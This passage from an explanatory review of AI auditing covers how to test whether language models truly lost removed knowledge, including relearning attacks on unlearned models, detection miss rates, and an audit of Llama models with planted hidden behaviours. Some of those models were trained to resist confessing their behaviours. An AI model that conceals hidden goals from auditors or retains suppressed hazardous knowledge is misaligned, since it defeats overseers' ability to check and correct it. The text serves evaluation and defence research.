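| Filtering, plus suppression during pretraining | – | 2.09 million |

The two columns are not comparable, because the models, data and target losses differ. Within the biology column, the RMU model relearned about seven times faster than the filtered ones, which suggests that much of its knowledge had survived. The medicine column doesn't contradict this, because RMU was applied to a filtered model that had little knowledge left to suppress. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap in their largest models, where the RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens to relearn than one trained with medical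 tokens removed, but only 1.5 times fewer than one trained with medical documents removed. The test's result therefore depends on how thoroughly the developer filtered the comparison model's data.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one step that made medical text less likely. The resulting model needed about 20 times as much text as the filtered model to relearn medicine, though this was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of what it was trained on in pretraining. Slow relearning can therefore come from active suppression, and a model could relearn more slowly than one that never had the knowledge and still contain some of it. Glarou and Jaggi leave open how much their model retained.

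Models trained on filtered data can resist fine-tuning for much longer when they are tested on answering questions. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' study resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than models given protections after training.

Retraining on unrelated text is often a cleaner test, because such text can't teach the missing knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that unlearned models tend to recover content this way, whereas a model retrained without the content ideally should not. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores didn't change, while circuit breaking, another method applied after training, quickly stopped working. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), training on Wikipedia text restored the original biology benchmark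 scores of models unlearned with older methods. None of the methods tested there, including the paper's own, withstood fine-tuning attacks.

A model whose general abilities are damaged can look as if it has forgotten a specific concept. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions treated with forms of RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. An auditor should therefore also test unrelated abilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that gains are hard to compare between models that start at different accuracies, so it compares models with nearly equal starting accuracy, using their accuracy on held-out questions after retraining.

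### How often the method misses a concept that is there

The strength of a negative result depends on how reliably the method finds concepts that are present. Suppose an auditor plants 20 concepts in copies of a model and the method finds 12. A single search would then miss a concept that is present about 40% of the time. With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for this miss rate runs from about 19% to 64%.

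The miss rate is not the probability that the concept remains, which also depends on how likely it was to be there before the search. If that probability was 50% and the method never gives false alarms, a negative result lowers it to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

If the parent model had the concept and most concepts survive such an update, a starting value of 90% may be more realistic. The result is then 78%, so the concept is probably still there.

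Repeating the search helps only if the misses are independent. If the method always finds the same 12 planted concepts and never finds the other 8, the miss rate stays at 40% no matter how often the auditor repeats the search.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured detection rates on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the behaviour.

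| Test | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools, easiest type of model | 51.3% |
| Average over all tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% |

The best tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. An auditor who tested a tool only on the easiest models would greatly overstate how well it works on the hardest ones.

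The misses were also far from independent. Using ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one model. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised the latter to eight of 16, because the agent could use features about AI governance to choose its questions. Across all the models, however, sparse autoencoders helped little.

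These rates apply to an agent that didn't know what it was looking for, and an auditor tracking a named concept has an easier task. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of the model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours can vary with how researchers trained the behaviours into the model, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to natural ones.

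The test also has to confirm that the planted change took hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. If five of the 20 planted concepts in the earlier example had never taken hold, the true detection rate would be 12 out of 15, or 80%, and the miss rate only 20%.

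### What these tests can bound

Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let W be the model's weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(W; Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other. In other words, the weights would be no different, apart from random variation in training, if history had gone the other way. Proving this would require ruling out every possible way of extracting the answer from the weights, and an auditor can try only some of them.

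Failed attempts to recover a capability show only how hard it was to recover with the methods tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such tests give a lower bound on the worst a model could do, because a different attack might work better. Their models trained on filtered data could also answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model that has never learned something may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. A defensible finding includes the attack and its budget, such as "After 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on relevant text, the model scored no higher than one that had never learned the subject."
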